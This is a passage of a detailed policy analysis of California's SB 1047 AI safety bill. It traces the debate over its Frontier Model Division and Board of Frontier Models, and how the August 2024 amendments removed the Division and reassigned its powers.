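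The greater weakness was that the bill did not define the Board's categories. Meta, which opposed SB 1047, released models that anyone could download, so one of its employees might have qualified for either the industry seat or the open-source seat. An academic member could have had research funding from a developer, and the two legislative appointees could have come from anywhere. Industry could in theory have gained a majority if the Governor and the Legislature allowed it. No seat was reserved for a safety researcher, a consumer advocate or an expert on weapons. A later version of the Board, described in thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, had nine members and a wider range of required backgrounds.

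The bill also had no confidentiality or recusal rule for Board members. The Division would have held developers' safety protocols and the full versions of their incident reports, so a Board member who worked for one developer might have asked to see a competitor's files. California's general ethics laws limit officials' participation in decisions that affect their own finances, but SB 1047 should have directly addressed access to these files.

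Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* raised the opposite worry, that politicians would control the Board. The group, which opposed the bill, pointed out that every member had to be confirmed by the Senate or appointed by the Legislature. It argued that a party controlling the Legislature would control the Division and, through it, California's whole AI industry. It also criticized the lack of term limits.

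Context Fund was right that no member would have been independent of elected officials. But the Senate could only have accepted or rejected the Governor's three choices, so the Legislature could not have filled a majority of the seats by itself. Controlling the Division would also have meant far less than controlling the industry, because the Division could not license models or fine companies, developers could reject its guidance, and its thresholds could not cover new models that cost less than $100 million to train.

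Those restrictions would have done more than the Board to prevent abuse of the Division's powers. The Board would have added public meetings and a few outside views, but it would have been a weak check on the Governor, who would have had power over its majority and its executive officer. It would have been more independent with fixed terms, a ban on members employed by covered developers and a required public vote on each new threshold, but the July text included none of these.

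## Arguments for and against a new agency with wide discretion, 2024

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, asked lawmakers to remove the Division from SB 1047. The bill was then before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider it before the full Assembly. Anthropic did not support the bill as written, but promised its support if lawmakers accepted all its amendments.

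The trade associations that criticized the Division mostly wanted to stop the bill. Anthropic thought private companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks and wanted the state to strengthen that incentive. It disagreed with the bill's supporters about whether the state should judge developers' precautions before anything had gone wrong.

### Anthropic's case against the Division

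Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have safety plans, describe them honestly to the public and have good reason to make them work. It already had its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. After applying the policy to two major product launches, the company considered it a reasonable burden for any developer that could spend $100 million training a model.

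The same experience made Anthropic doubt that the state could write good standards. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months on the policy, the first of its kind in the industry, yet the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic wrote that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". It saw a substantial risk that the bill and state agencies would be wrong about how to prevent a catastrophe. Companies might then spend time and money on requirements that did little good, and detailed early rules might lock the industry into poor methods.

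Anthropic called the mandate of the agencies involved "broad yet vague", because they would have to define standards in a fast-moving field that had none. It added that the agencies had no firsthand experience developing frontier models. Anthropic warned that the Division might harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies, depending on its "opinions or political agenda".

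The complaint about wide powers fits the spring version of the bill better than the July text. By the time Anthropic wrote, developers only had to consider the Division's guidance, and the Division had lost its power to accredit auditors. It could still have reached smaller companies by lowering the threshold for fine-tuning, because that threshold had no minimum cost. Anthropic was also right that the Division lacked experience, but so does almost any new regulator, and the state could have hired people who had worked on large models.

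### Deterrence after a catastrophe

Anthropic proposed leaving most judgments about safety until after a catastrophe. The developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm, the state could sue only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

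If a catastrophe happened, courts would examine the developer's protocol. The developer would share liability if the protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted AI developers with the manufacturer of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. The manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that use, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse destructive requests. Anthropic therefore thought the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

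Suppose a company used a short multiple-choice quiz to test whether its model could help make a biological weapon. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued the company for inadequate testing as soon as the violation was discovered. Under Anthropic's plan, the company could have released the model, and its choice of test would have counted against it only if someone had used the model in an attack that better testing might have prevented.

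Anthropic argued that this plan made the Division unnecessary. The state would no longer set standards for protocols, so it would not need an office to write them. Other changes in the letter would have removed most of the Division's remaining work.

| Subject | July 3 text | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocols | Developers file them with the Division | Developers publish a redacted version and keep a copy for five years |
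| Computing threshold for new models | The Division can raise or lower it | The Government Operations Agency can only raise it |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations, which the Division can change | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
| Safety incidents | Developers report to the Division within 72 hours | Developers report within 15 days, to an unspecified recipient |

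The blank in the last row points to a problem with the plan, because someone would still have had to read incident reports and notice when a company was not following its protocol. If a company promised a test by outside biologists and then ran a shortened version, the Attorney General would have needed technical advice to decide whether it had broken its promise. Whistleblowers might have revealed what happened, but they could not have provided an independent assessment. The state could have hired consultants for each case, but nobody would have been watching for problems between cases.

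Anthropic's liability rule also relied on best practices, though the company had argued that the field had not established any. It expected companies to develop them through experiment. If a catastrophe had happened first, a court would have had to compare a few companies' plans and weigh conflicting expert testimony to decide what a careful developer should have done. Developers would have faced an uncertain standard in court instead of uncertain guidance from the Division.

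### Dean Ball on how a regulator might grow

After the June amendments, policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Division in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He predicted that any regulator of AI models would gradually start regulating how people used them, which better drafting could not easily prevent. He assumed that over 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the economic interests of politically powerful groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups could put pressure on regulators.

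Ball imagined a Division employee in a world where the predicted catastrophes never came. The Division could not approve or reject models, so its staff would have little to do beyond filing certifications. Parents would start teaching their children at home with frontier models, and public schools would lose students. Teachers' unions would ask lawmakers to act, and lawmakers would turn to the Division because it employed the state's experts on those models.

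The Division's budget would depend on the Legislature, and lawmakers might reward enforcement with more employees and broader powers. Its staff might therefore reread a developer's certification, find the safety claims unconvincing and help start a lawsuit.

Parts of this story conflict with the bill. Under the bill, only the Attorney General could have sued, and only over breaches of its safety duties, which did not cover biased lessons or state curriculum standards. But Ball presented the story as a warning about model regulators in general, and it ends with a new law expanding the regulator's powers. A legislature can more easily give an existing office another task than create a new office. Even without the Division, though, California could have regulated AI in schools through its education department, so removing the Division would not have removed the political pressure.

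Ball also thought the Division could have used the fine-tuning threshold to cover almost any model relevant to education or legal services, perhaps by setting different thresholds for different industries. A threshold aimed at tutoring software would have been easy to challenge, because the bill directed the Division to focus on the models with the greatest risk of critical harm. A low threshold for every industry would have been easier to defend, because the Division could have cited evidence that a little fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous. But it would also have covered many harmless models. Ball had found a real problem, although a minimum cost for fine-tuning could have solved it without abolishing the Division.

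In the comments on the Hyperdimensional essay, one reader shared Ball's concerns but feared that having no agency could be worse. If a scandal involving AI broke out, the reader argued, politicians would pass new and probably broader rules during the panic. Ball called this a reasonable concern but thought there were much cheaper ways to prepare than "a permanent regulatory agency". He wanted the Attorney General or other law enforcement bodies to intervene narrowly, and objected to employing people whose only job would be to regulate advanced AI.

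Ball's two replies are hard to reconcile. A prosecutor with no specialists would find it harder to keep an intervention narrow, because that requires understanding which part of a model or test was at fault. But specialists have an interest in finding work for themselves. Closing the Division after a fixed period unless lawmakers renewed it would have addressed some of that worry, but the July text had no such limit.

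After the July amendments, Ball wrote in a comment on Hyperdimensional that the bill had improved "a great deal". He still opposed it because of its unclear safety standards, unpredictable liability and the Division. Anthropic's alternative would probably not have fully won him over, since he also objected to the liability. In an essay co-written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball (2025) described the wider dispute as one between regulating models and regulating their uses, and argued for a third approach focused on large developers.

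### Trade associations, startups and investors

The California Chamber of Commerce and nine other business groups wanted AI standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization to take priority over the Division's. In a May 8 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association that signed it, they said the Division would have an "ambiguous and ambitious purview". They feared it would develop new safety tests and benchmarks that conflicted with federal ones.

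That request was reasonable in May, when a developer without an exemption still had to implement guidance from several sources and the bill did not say what to do if they conflicted. Ball had made the same point in February in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. The June amendments reduced the problem by letting a developer consider two conflicting recommendations and choose one, but a rule giving federal standards priority would have helped more.

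The coalition also worried about the security of documents sent to the state, and suggested that companies keep them instead. The Division would have held detailed safety protocols from several leading developers, which could have interested competitors and foreign spies. But it would have had no power to inspect a company's offices, so it might never have seen documents kept there. The suggestion would have worked only if lawmakers had also let the Division examine records on site.

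The coalition also estimated that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, without separating the Division's cost from CalCompute's, and predicted that developers would move their operations out of California. Ball agreed with the coalition on much else, but wrote that moving would not help because the bill would apply to anyone who distributed a covered model in the state. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up its Californian customers.

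Other critics emphasized the Division's money and independence. Some of their descriptions were more accurate than others:

- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called the Division a "new enforcement authority" in ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024). The Division would have received certifications, but it could not have sued or fined anyone.
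- From the New World, a newsletter that favored startups and open-source AI, warned of "unelected bureaucrats" who could change standards at will. This was closest to the truth before June, when the Division could have created obligations through guidance.
- The signatories of a June letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) thought that following guidance from several sources and paying the Division's fees would be expensive and slow for many companies.
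- The think tank behind the Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* objected to charging large AI companies for the Division, and suspected that the state's budget deficit was the reason.

In a letter of March 11, the technology trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) warned that the bill might protect the largest companies from competition because it treated existing models, and models built on them, more leniently than new ones. A startup that trained its own model would have had to meet duties that a company adapting an established model could avoid. The group did not mention the Division, but fixed fees and paperwork could have added to the startup's disadvantage.

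This objection was strong in March, because the bill could then have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. Once the $100 million minimum applied, few startups could have trained a covered model. The risk then fell on startups that fine-tuned other companies' models, which was the opposite of the advantage the Chamber of Progress had described.

Prominent investors objected mainly to the bill as a whole. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2024), that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. In a later letter to Wiener, the firm complained of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Removing the Division would not have resolved either complaint unless lawmakers had also changed developers' duties.

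Tech Brew (2024) reported that Wiener had already cited the Division in a July 1 answer to a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator, telling them it could revisit the figure of 10^26 operations after 2027. Ball saw this discretion as a danger, but Wiener presented it as a way to keep the law from becoming outdated.

### The case for keeping the Division

Supporters spoke much less about the Division than opponents did. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted three groups of supporters, and none of them mentioned the Division. Their broader reasons for supporting the bill are still a strong argument for an expert office.

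One argument for the agency was that no other government seemed likely to do the job. At the April 23 hearing, according to CalMatters, Wiener said Congress was "paralyzed" on the issue and a president could revoke an executive order "in a heartbeat". President Trump did revoke the main federal order on AI in January 2025. A state office would have been less exposed to changes in Washington, although the California Legislature could have refused to fund it.

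At the hearing, vice chair Scott Wilk also gave, without intending to, an example of why lawmakers might need such an office. He said the subject was "over our heads" for many legislators, and that he had abstained in the Judiciary Committee for that reason. He had since read more about AI and voted for the bill. A legislature that struggles to understand the technology will also struggle to update technical thresholds every few years. Experts in a permanent office could at least tell legislators when the thresholds no longer made sense.

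Delay was another concern. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". A failure reaches a court after someone sues, whereas the Division would have received reports of thefts and failed safeguards within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. If three companies had reported similar failures in one year, the Division could have warned other companies, while separate lawsuits might never have revealed the pattern.

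The Attorney General would also have benefited from technical help. Before suing over an inadequate protocol, state lawyers would have had to understand what its tests measured and whether better ones existed. Experts hired for a single case would not have read every developer's filings. The Division's staff would have known what other companies were doing and could have advised on whether a case was strong enough to bring.

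Supporters also doubted that companies would judge themselves fairly. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that they did not trust companies' own governance arrangements to overcome them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the April hearing that the bill would make developers test for hazards and report their findings to the government.

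This argument supports a stronger office than the one in the bill. The Division would have relied on companies' own filings and on auditors the companies chose, so companies would still have assessed themselves, though more visibly.

Wiener defended the bill partly by stressing that it left out the government licensing and pre-release approval of models that some people wanted. He told the April hearing that he was "not looking to micromanage" companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked him who would decide which risks were reasonable, since many people in Silicon Valley feared that officials would abuse their discretion. He called the bill "light-touch" in many ways.

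That defense was fair, but it also limits the benefit supporters could claim, because an office that cannot block a release is less likely to stop dangerous products as well as useful ones.

At least one company that might have had to deal with the Division supported the bill. Imbue, an AI startup that expected it might build covered models, wrote that developers could use robust safety practices and stay competitive, in a letter quoted on the bill's campaign page, *Support for SB 1047*. Its support weakens the claim that no small developer could operate under the bill, but does not show how most startups would have fared.

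### Guidance backed by penalties

Anthropic called the bill's enforcement "prescriptive", although it acknowledged that developers only had to "consider" state guidance. The description was legally wrong but partly right in practice, because a company that rejected the Division's advice might have had to defend its own method in court.

Suppose the Division recommended a test that cost $500,000, and a company had spent $100 million on computing for its model. The highest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million. If skipping the test raised the company's chance of losing a lawsuit by 10 percentage points, the expected cost of skipping it would have been $1 million, before legal fees. The company would probably have run the test, even if it considered it useless.

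A $3 million test would have been easier to refuse at that size. But if the model had used $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million and the expected cost of refusing $10 million. The largest developers, which could best afford tests, would therefore have felt the most pressure to follow the Division's advice.

The Division's other tasks would have increased that pressure. It could have written the guidance, advised the Attorney General that a company had violated the law, and drafted model instructions for the jury. A company might have felt safer rejecting a federal recommendation than one from an office with influence over a possible trial. Lawmakers could have reduced this problem by having another body draft the jury instructions.

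Most of the pressure would have remained without the Division, though, because it came from the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred and from the vague standard of "reasonable assurance". Companies would have faced the same penalties but, without guidance, known less about how to avoid them. A company that followed the Division's advice would have had useful evidence that it had acted reasonably.

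Anthropic avoided this difficulty by proposing to remove both the Division and most penalties that applied before any harm occurred. Removing only the Division could have left developers worse off. The guide by thezvi accurately described guidance in a later version of the bill as "not mandatory", but a developer would still have had to consider what might happen in court if it didn't follow the guidance.

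### Harms too large to pay for

Liability encourages care by making companies pay for the damage they cause. It works less well when the damage exceeds what a company owns, because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *d* how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and *H* the damage the catastrophe would cause. Society gains from the precaution if *c* is less than *d* × *H*. A company that can pay at most *A* will compare *c* with *d* times the smaller of *H* and *A*.

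Suppose a $30 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. Its expected benefit to society is $50 million, so the company should take it. But a company with only $10 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $10 million, and skipping it saves the company money. Even a company with $60 billion might skip the precaution if it expected to win half of such lawsuits, because the precaution would then reduce its expected liability by only $25 million.

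This calculation leaves out other reasons a company has to avoid a disaster. Its business might collapse, and its executives would presumably not want to cause mass deaths. Liability would also have worked better near the bottom of the bill's range of critical harms, since several developers could have paid for $500 million of damage. It would have worked worst for the largest disasters, which were the main reason for the bill.

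Deterrence also depends on a company's own estimate of the danger, because an executive who thinks a disaster is impossible will not spend much to prevent it, however large the possible damages. Anthropic thought its plan should appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril". But that choice would also have put the public at risk, and the public would have had no say in it.

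Penalizing a company before it causes harm has an advantage, because the company can usually afford the penalty and the state does not have to wait for deaths. But SB 1047's penalties were small compared with the example above. A company that spent $100 million on computing would have faced a first penalty of at most $10 million for skipping a $30 million precaution. Later violations could have brought penalties of up to $30 million, the same as the precaution's cost. Early information might have let the state act before a disaster, and was probably worth more than the penalties.

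Replacing the Division with liability would not have satisfied all the bill's opponents either. The California Chamber of Commerce posted a study, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), in which Encina Advisors predicted that uncertainty over liability would cause substantial parts of the state's AI industry to close or leave. Encina did not mention the Division. It did not estimate how many companies would leave either, and it admitted that the losses were difficult to quantify. Its figures mostly measure the industry's size, so they are weak evidence that companies would leave.

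### Capture and outdated thresholds

Ball also said, in a reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional, that regulatory capture was quite likely because AI companies would pay the salaries of the Division's staff through fees. The bill made this link less direct, because the fees were compulsory and the Legislature controlled the spending. A company could not have cut the Division's budget by withholding its fee.

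The Division's need for information and experienced staff would have given companies more influence over it. It would have learned about new models mainly from their developers, and many qualified applicants would have come from those developers or hoped to work for them later. This is a familiar problem for regulators. Limits on staff moving between the Division and the companies it oversaw could have reduced the problem, but would also have made hiring harder.

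Ball also feared pressure from teachers' unions and other opponents of AI. One of his readers pointed out that wealthy technology companies could lobby in the opposite direction and leave the Division doing nothing. Both could happen on different issues, but narrowing the Division's powers would help only with overreach and would make the problem of an idle regulator worse.

Taking away the Division's discretion would have made it harder to keep the bill's thresholds current. The business coalition's May letter, published by SIIA, predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that the law would then have to change again. Yet the coalition also complained when the Senate gave the Division the job of issuing guidance on thresholds. Its own solution was to wait for federal standards.

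Anthropic accepted that the thresholds would need updating, but its plan would have let the Government Operations Agency only raise them, after public notice and comment. Companies would therefore not have had to fear that an official would extend the law to them. If cheaper models had become dangerous, however, the Legislature would have had to extend the law to cover them.

This restriction would have changed less than it appears to for newly trained models, because the $100 million minimum already limited how far the Division could expand the bill's coverage. It would have mattered more for fine-tuned models, where Anthropic's $10 million floor would have protected small companies. Even if it could only raise the thresholds, the Government Operations Agency would have needed people who could tell when a model trained with 10^26 operations had become harmless.

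## The Division is removed, August 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on August 15, 2024, about three weeks after Anthropic's letter. The committee had 315 bills on its suspense file that day, and the chair, Buffy Wicks, read out the results by author's name with almost no discussion. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), she announced that SB 1047 would go to the floor "with author's amendments to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the CalCompute provisions. She did not mention the Division. The vote was a "B roll call", committee shorthand that normally means Democrats voted yes and Republicans voted no.

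Wiener's press release on the amendments listed the elimination of the Division among the main changes, along with the end of the perjury penalty, the new standard of reasonable care, a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and limits on penalties before any harm had occurred. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the changes in more detail in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended text followed on August 19.

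The amendments also moved CalCompute. A 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency would have planned the computing cluster, and the University of California would have housed it if possible. The university, rather than the Department of Technology, could then have accepted private donations for it. This addressed the Future of Life Institute's concern that AI companies might fund a department that helped regulate them.

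### What happened to each of the Division's powers

The table compares the July 3 text with the enrolled bill.

| Power | July 3 text | Enrolled bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications | Developers file them yearly with the Division, under penalty of perjury. The Division reviews them and publishes a summary. | Developers file yearly "statements of compliance" with the Attorney General, who has no duty to review or summarize them. | Moved and narrowed |
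| Incident reports | Developers report to the Division within 72 hours. The Division publishes the reports without names. | Developers report to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Nobody has to publish the reports. | Moved and narrowed |
| Safety guidance | The Division issues it and reviews it every 24 months. | The Government Operations Agency issues it every year, with the Board's approval. | Moved |
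| Computing thresholds | The Division resets them every year from 2027. | The Government Operations Agency resets them every year from 2027, with the Board's approval. | Moved |
| Auditor rules | The Division issues guidance that does not bind auditors. | The Government Operations Agency issues binding regulations, with the Board's approval. | Moved and strengthened |
| Advice to the Attorney General | The Division advises on possible violations. | No office has this duty. | Dropped |
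| Emergency advice | The Division describes likely AI emergencies and appoints a committee to advise the Governor. | No office has this duty. | Dropped |
| Open-source committee | The Division appoints it. | The bill does not provide for one. | Dropped |
| Jury instructions | The Division drafts them for the Judicial Council. | No office drafts them, but the bill lists similar factors for courts to consider. | Dropped |
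| Fees | The Division charges developers for its costs. | The bill has no fees and no special fund. | Dropped |

Calvin described the thresholds, the safety guidance and the auditor rules as the Division's three most important responsibilities. All three stayed within the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the Division. The agency's secretary could have set up a small team of AI specialists to do this work. But a later secretary could have broken up that team without asking the Legislature, whereas closing the Division would have taken a new law.

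The amendments required at least as many regulations and as much guidance as before. Under the July text, the Division would have issued one regulation a year and reviewed its guidance every two years. The enrolled bill required two sets of regulations and new guidance every year, with the first of each due by January 1, 2027. Audits were to start a year before that deadline, so auditors in 2026 might have had only their profession's best practices to follow, in a field where few people had ever audited a safety protocol.

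The new safety guidance and the auditor regulations both had to be at least consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This partly met the business coalition's request that federal standards take priority over the state's. California could still have added its own recommendations, as long as they did not contradict the federal ones.

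One change gave the state slightly more room in setting thresholds. The July version required the thresholds to apply to the models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harm. The enrolled bill changed this to "significant risk", which more models could meet. The new wording would have been less useful to a company challenging a low threshold in court.

The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, however, limited the state much more than before. If 10^18 operations cost $1, $10 million buys 10^25. The agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^25, but any further reduction would have had no effect. A company that spent $100,000 adapting someone else's covered model could no longer have become its developer, whatever threshold the agency set.

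### Rules in one office, reports in another

The Division would have both read developers' filings and written the guidance. The enrolled bill split these jobs between two offices and did not require them to share information.

This could have made the thresholds harder to set well. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to consider how much computing power had gone into covered models that were reasonably likely to cause a critical harm. The best evidence about such models would have been in developers' statements of compliance and incident reports, which went to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could presumably have passed on what the agency needed, but the bill didn't require it.

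The split could also have hidden a pattern of similar failures at several companies. At the Division, the same staff could have read the incident reports and revised the security guidance. Under the enrolled bill, the reports would have gone to the Attorney General's office, which might have had no one able to recognize the pattern, and the people writing the next year's guidance might not have learned of the incidents.

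The bill had previously required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports only to the Division. The enrolled bill would have made them publish both, with redactions allowed for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The Attorney General could have asked for the full versions. Researchers and journalists could have compared companies' plans themselves, although the redactions might have covered the most useful test results. Calvin expected audits to keep companies from redacting too much.

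Two smaller changes also meant that fewer people would have given or received information. The Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner could still have passed whistleblower complaints to the Governor or released them to the public, but the bill no longer mentioned an expert office to receive them. Operators of large computing clusters would still have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from federal and other standard-setting bodies, but no longer any guidance from the state.

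Losing the Division's advice would have mattered most when the Attorney General was deciding whether to sue. The enrolled bill allowed percentage penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The July text would also have allowed them when a company skipped a test it had promised to run, even if the lapse caused no such harm or threat.

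The Attorney General could still have asked a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The July text allowed orders to modify, shut down or delete a model only after an injury or under an imminent threat. The enrolled bill left out that condition and the references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin explained that existing California law already set a high bar by allowing injunctions only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. To meet that standard before any harm occurred, the state would have needed expert evidence about the danger of a particular model, and the Division's staff would have been most useful in such cases.

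Removing the perjury penalty left another gap. In his press release, Wiener described the change as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones, and he considered civil penalties a good deterrent against lying to the government. But the enrolled bill had no separate civil penalty for a false statement of compliance. Calvin pointed instead to existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies. That law might have covered a deliberate lie, though it was odd to rely on it after removing a criminal penalty that opponents had attacked for months.

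The amended bill dropped the Division's draft jury instructions but listed similar factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". This was an improvement because companies could read the factors in the statute, and the office advising on a lawsuit would no longer have helped write the jury's instructions.

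### The Board grows to nine seats

The Board of Frontier Models had been in the bill since June, when it was supposed to supervise the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed the Division but kept the Board, enlarged it and gave it a different office to supervise. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis encourages the mistaken view that the Board replaced the Division by describing the Board as "a new state agency" that would have overseen the development of these models. Some online bill trackers wrongly list the Division as part of the bill that passed, although the enrolled bill does not mention it.

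The enlarged Board would have had these members from January 1, 2026:

| Required background | Seats | Who chooses | Does the Senate confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source community | 1 | Governor | Yes |
| AI industry | 1 | Governor | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 1 | Governor | Yes |
| AI safety | 1 | Governor | Yes |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | 1 | Governor | Yes |
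| Academia, with expertise in AI | 2 | Speaker of the Assembly | No |
| None | 2 | Senate Rules Committee | No |

The three new specialist seats matched the harms the bill covered much better than the old Board's seats had. An expert on biological weapons could have told the other members whether a recommended test would detect real help with making a pathogen or only textbook knowledge.

The amendments also added conflict-of-interest rules, which the July text lacked. Board members could not take instructions from anyone, hold an incompatible job or have a financial interest in a company subject to the Board's regulation. An employee of Meta or Anthropic who held company stock therefore could not have taken the industry seat. The Governor would have had to choose someone from a smaller AI company, or a former employee who had sold their shares. The bill did not make clear whether a professor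 with a research grant from a developer had a "financial interest".

Members could serve no more than eight consecutive years, which addressed Context Fund's complaint about term limits. But whoever appointed them could still dismiss them at any time. This weakened the rule against taking instructions, because fear of dismissal could influence a member's vote without an explicit instruction.

The Board's main power became clearer. The July version of the bill gave it "direct supervision" of the Division without specifying whether it could block a regulation. Under the enrolled bill, the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance could not have taken effect without the Board's approval. If the Board had rejected an agency proposal to lower the fine-tuning threshold, for example, the old threshold would have stayed in force.

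The Board had few other powers and was more a review panel than an agency in its own right. It could reject the agency's proposals but not issue its own. It would not have received developers' statements or incident reports, and it had no right to see an unredacted protocol. It could not inspect a company, order a test, delay a release, impose a fine or sue. The bill gave it an executive officer, whom the Governor could appoint and dismiss, but no budget.

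The board would still have been a weak check on the Governor, who would have chosen five of its nine members and also appoints the secretary who runs the Government Operations Agency. The Governor could therefore have influenced both the office that proposed a regulation and a majority of the people who voted on it.

The approval rule also created a new way to stall the law. If a governor had left the five seats empty, the Board might not have had enough members to act, and no regulation or guidance could have taken effect without its approval. The thresholds in the statute would still have applied, and developers would still have had to write protocols and hire auditors, but with no advice from the state on how to do either. The July text carried less of this risk because it did not clearly require a Board vote for the Division's work.

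### Why Wiener gave up the Division

Calvin wrote that the removal responded to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The phrase fairly described parts of the Division, since an emergency committee, an open-source committee and a set of jury instructions were a lot of work for a new office that might have received filings from five companies.

Reducing overhead is less convincing as an explanation for the whole change. The amendments added four people to the Board and gave the Government Operations Agency more frequent deadlines. If Wiener had wanted only to reduce overhead, he could have cut the side tasks and kept a small Division for filings and guidance. Assemblymember Irwin had suggested something similar in June, when she asked about giving the office fewer functions.

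In his press release, Wiener argued instead that the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement, so the amendment simplified the structure without greatly affecting the state's ability to hold bad actors accountable. He was right that the Division could never have sued a developer over its safety practices. But this only suggests that the loss was tolerable, and doesn't explain why he accepted it. His argument also leaves out the Division's job of telling the Attorney General when something looked wrong.

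A better explanation is that Anthropic, in its letter, had made the Division's removal one of its conditions for supporting the bill. Several other August changes resembled the company's proposals, including the public protocols, the $10 million figure for fine-tuning and the limits on penalties before harm. Support from a safety-minded AI company would have helped Wiener counter the claim that the bill was unworkable, and he could give up the Division while keeping the developers' main duties.

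News reports described the amendments as a concession to the industry more broadly. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that they were meant to make the bill "more palatable to Silicon Valley", and Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* described them as "designed to calm industry critics". Trade associations, investors and Dean Ball had also attacked the Division, so Anthropic's request was one of many, though probably the most influential. This doesn't prove what persuaded Wiener, since he could have been considering the change before the letter arrived.

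### Did cost force the change?

The committee removed the Division at a hearing on state spending, so cost is an obvious possible reason. Wicks opened the hearing by saying that a "pretty constrained budget environment" weighed on the committee's decisions.

Other results from the same day show that new offices were at risk. The committee held bills on an Office of Wildfire Technology and an Office of Language Access, according to CalMatters' transcript. It also held SB 893, a proposal for an AI research hub, according to the official list of results from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2024). Several other bills passed only after amendments removed a state body or reduced its work. But the committee did pass a bill on a California American Freedmen Affairs Agency, so it had no firm rule against new agencies.

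Wicks announced that many bills would pass "as amended", but SB 1047 passed with "author's amendments". This wording suggests that Wiener proposed the changes or at least agreed to present them as his own. He may have done so freely, or because he feared that the committee would otherwise hold the bill. Authors often negotiate such amendments in private before the hearing.

Neither Wicks's announcement nor Calvin's overview said how much the Division would cost. The business coalition's May estimate covered the whole bill, so it was little help in judging what the state would save by removing the Division.

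The savings might have been modest, because someone in the Attorney General's office would have had to receive the filings and decide what to do about them. SB 53, the AI bill that Wiener carried in 2025, is a rough comparison. It did not include the Division, but the California Legislature's staff still put its cost to the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, at "likely in the low millions of dollars annually". The two bills had different duties, so SB 1047's cost could have been higher or lower.

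The removal of the fees is the best evidence against cost as the main reason for removing the Division. The enrolled bill dropped both but still gave the Government Operations Agency three yearly tasks, so taxpayers would have paid for work that the AI companies could have funded. A lawmaker concerned mainly with the budget would more likely have kept the fees and sent them to the agency.

The tight budget probably made the Division easier to give up, since Wiener would have had to defend a new office in a year when the committee was rejecting others. But the budget does not explain the other August amendments, such as the limits on penalties or the new standard of care, which fit much better with an attempt to win over critics.

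### What Anthropic asked for and what it received

Anthropic described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" in an August 21 letter to Newsom signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table compares some of the company's July requests with the enrolled bill.

| Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the Division | Removes it, but gives three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency | Mostly met |
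| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years | Requires both, keeps the five years running from the end of the model's public use, and lets the Attorney General see the full version | Met, with more access for the state |
| Let the state only raise the computing threshold | Lets the state raise or lower it | Not met |
| Set the fine-tuning minimum at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Sets it at $10 million | Partly met |
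| Give developers 15 days to report incidents | Gives them 72 hours | Not met |
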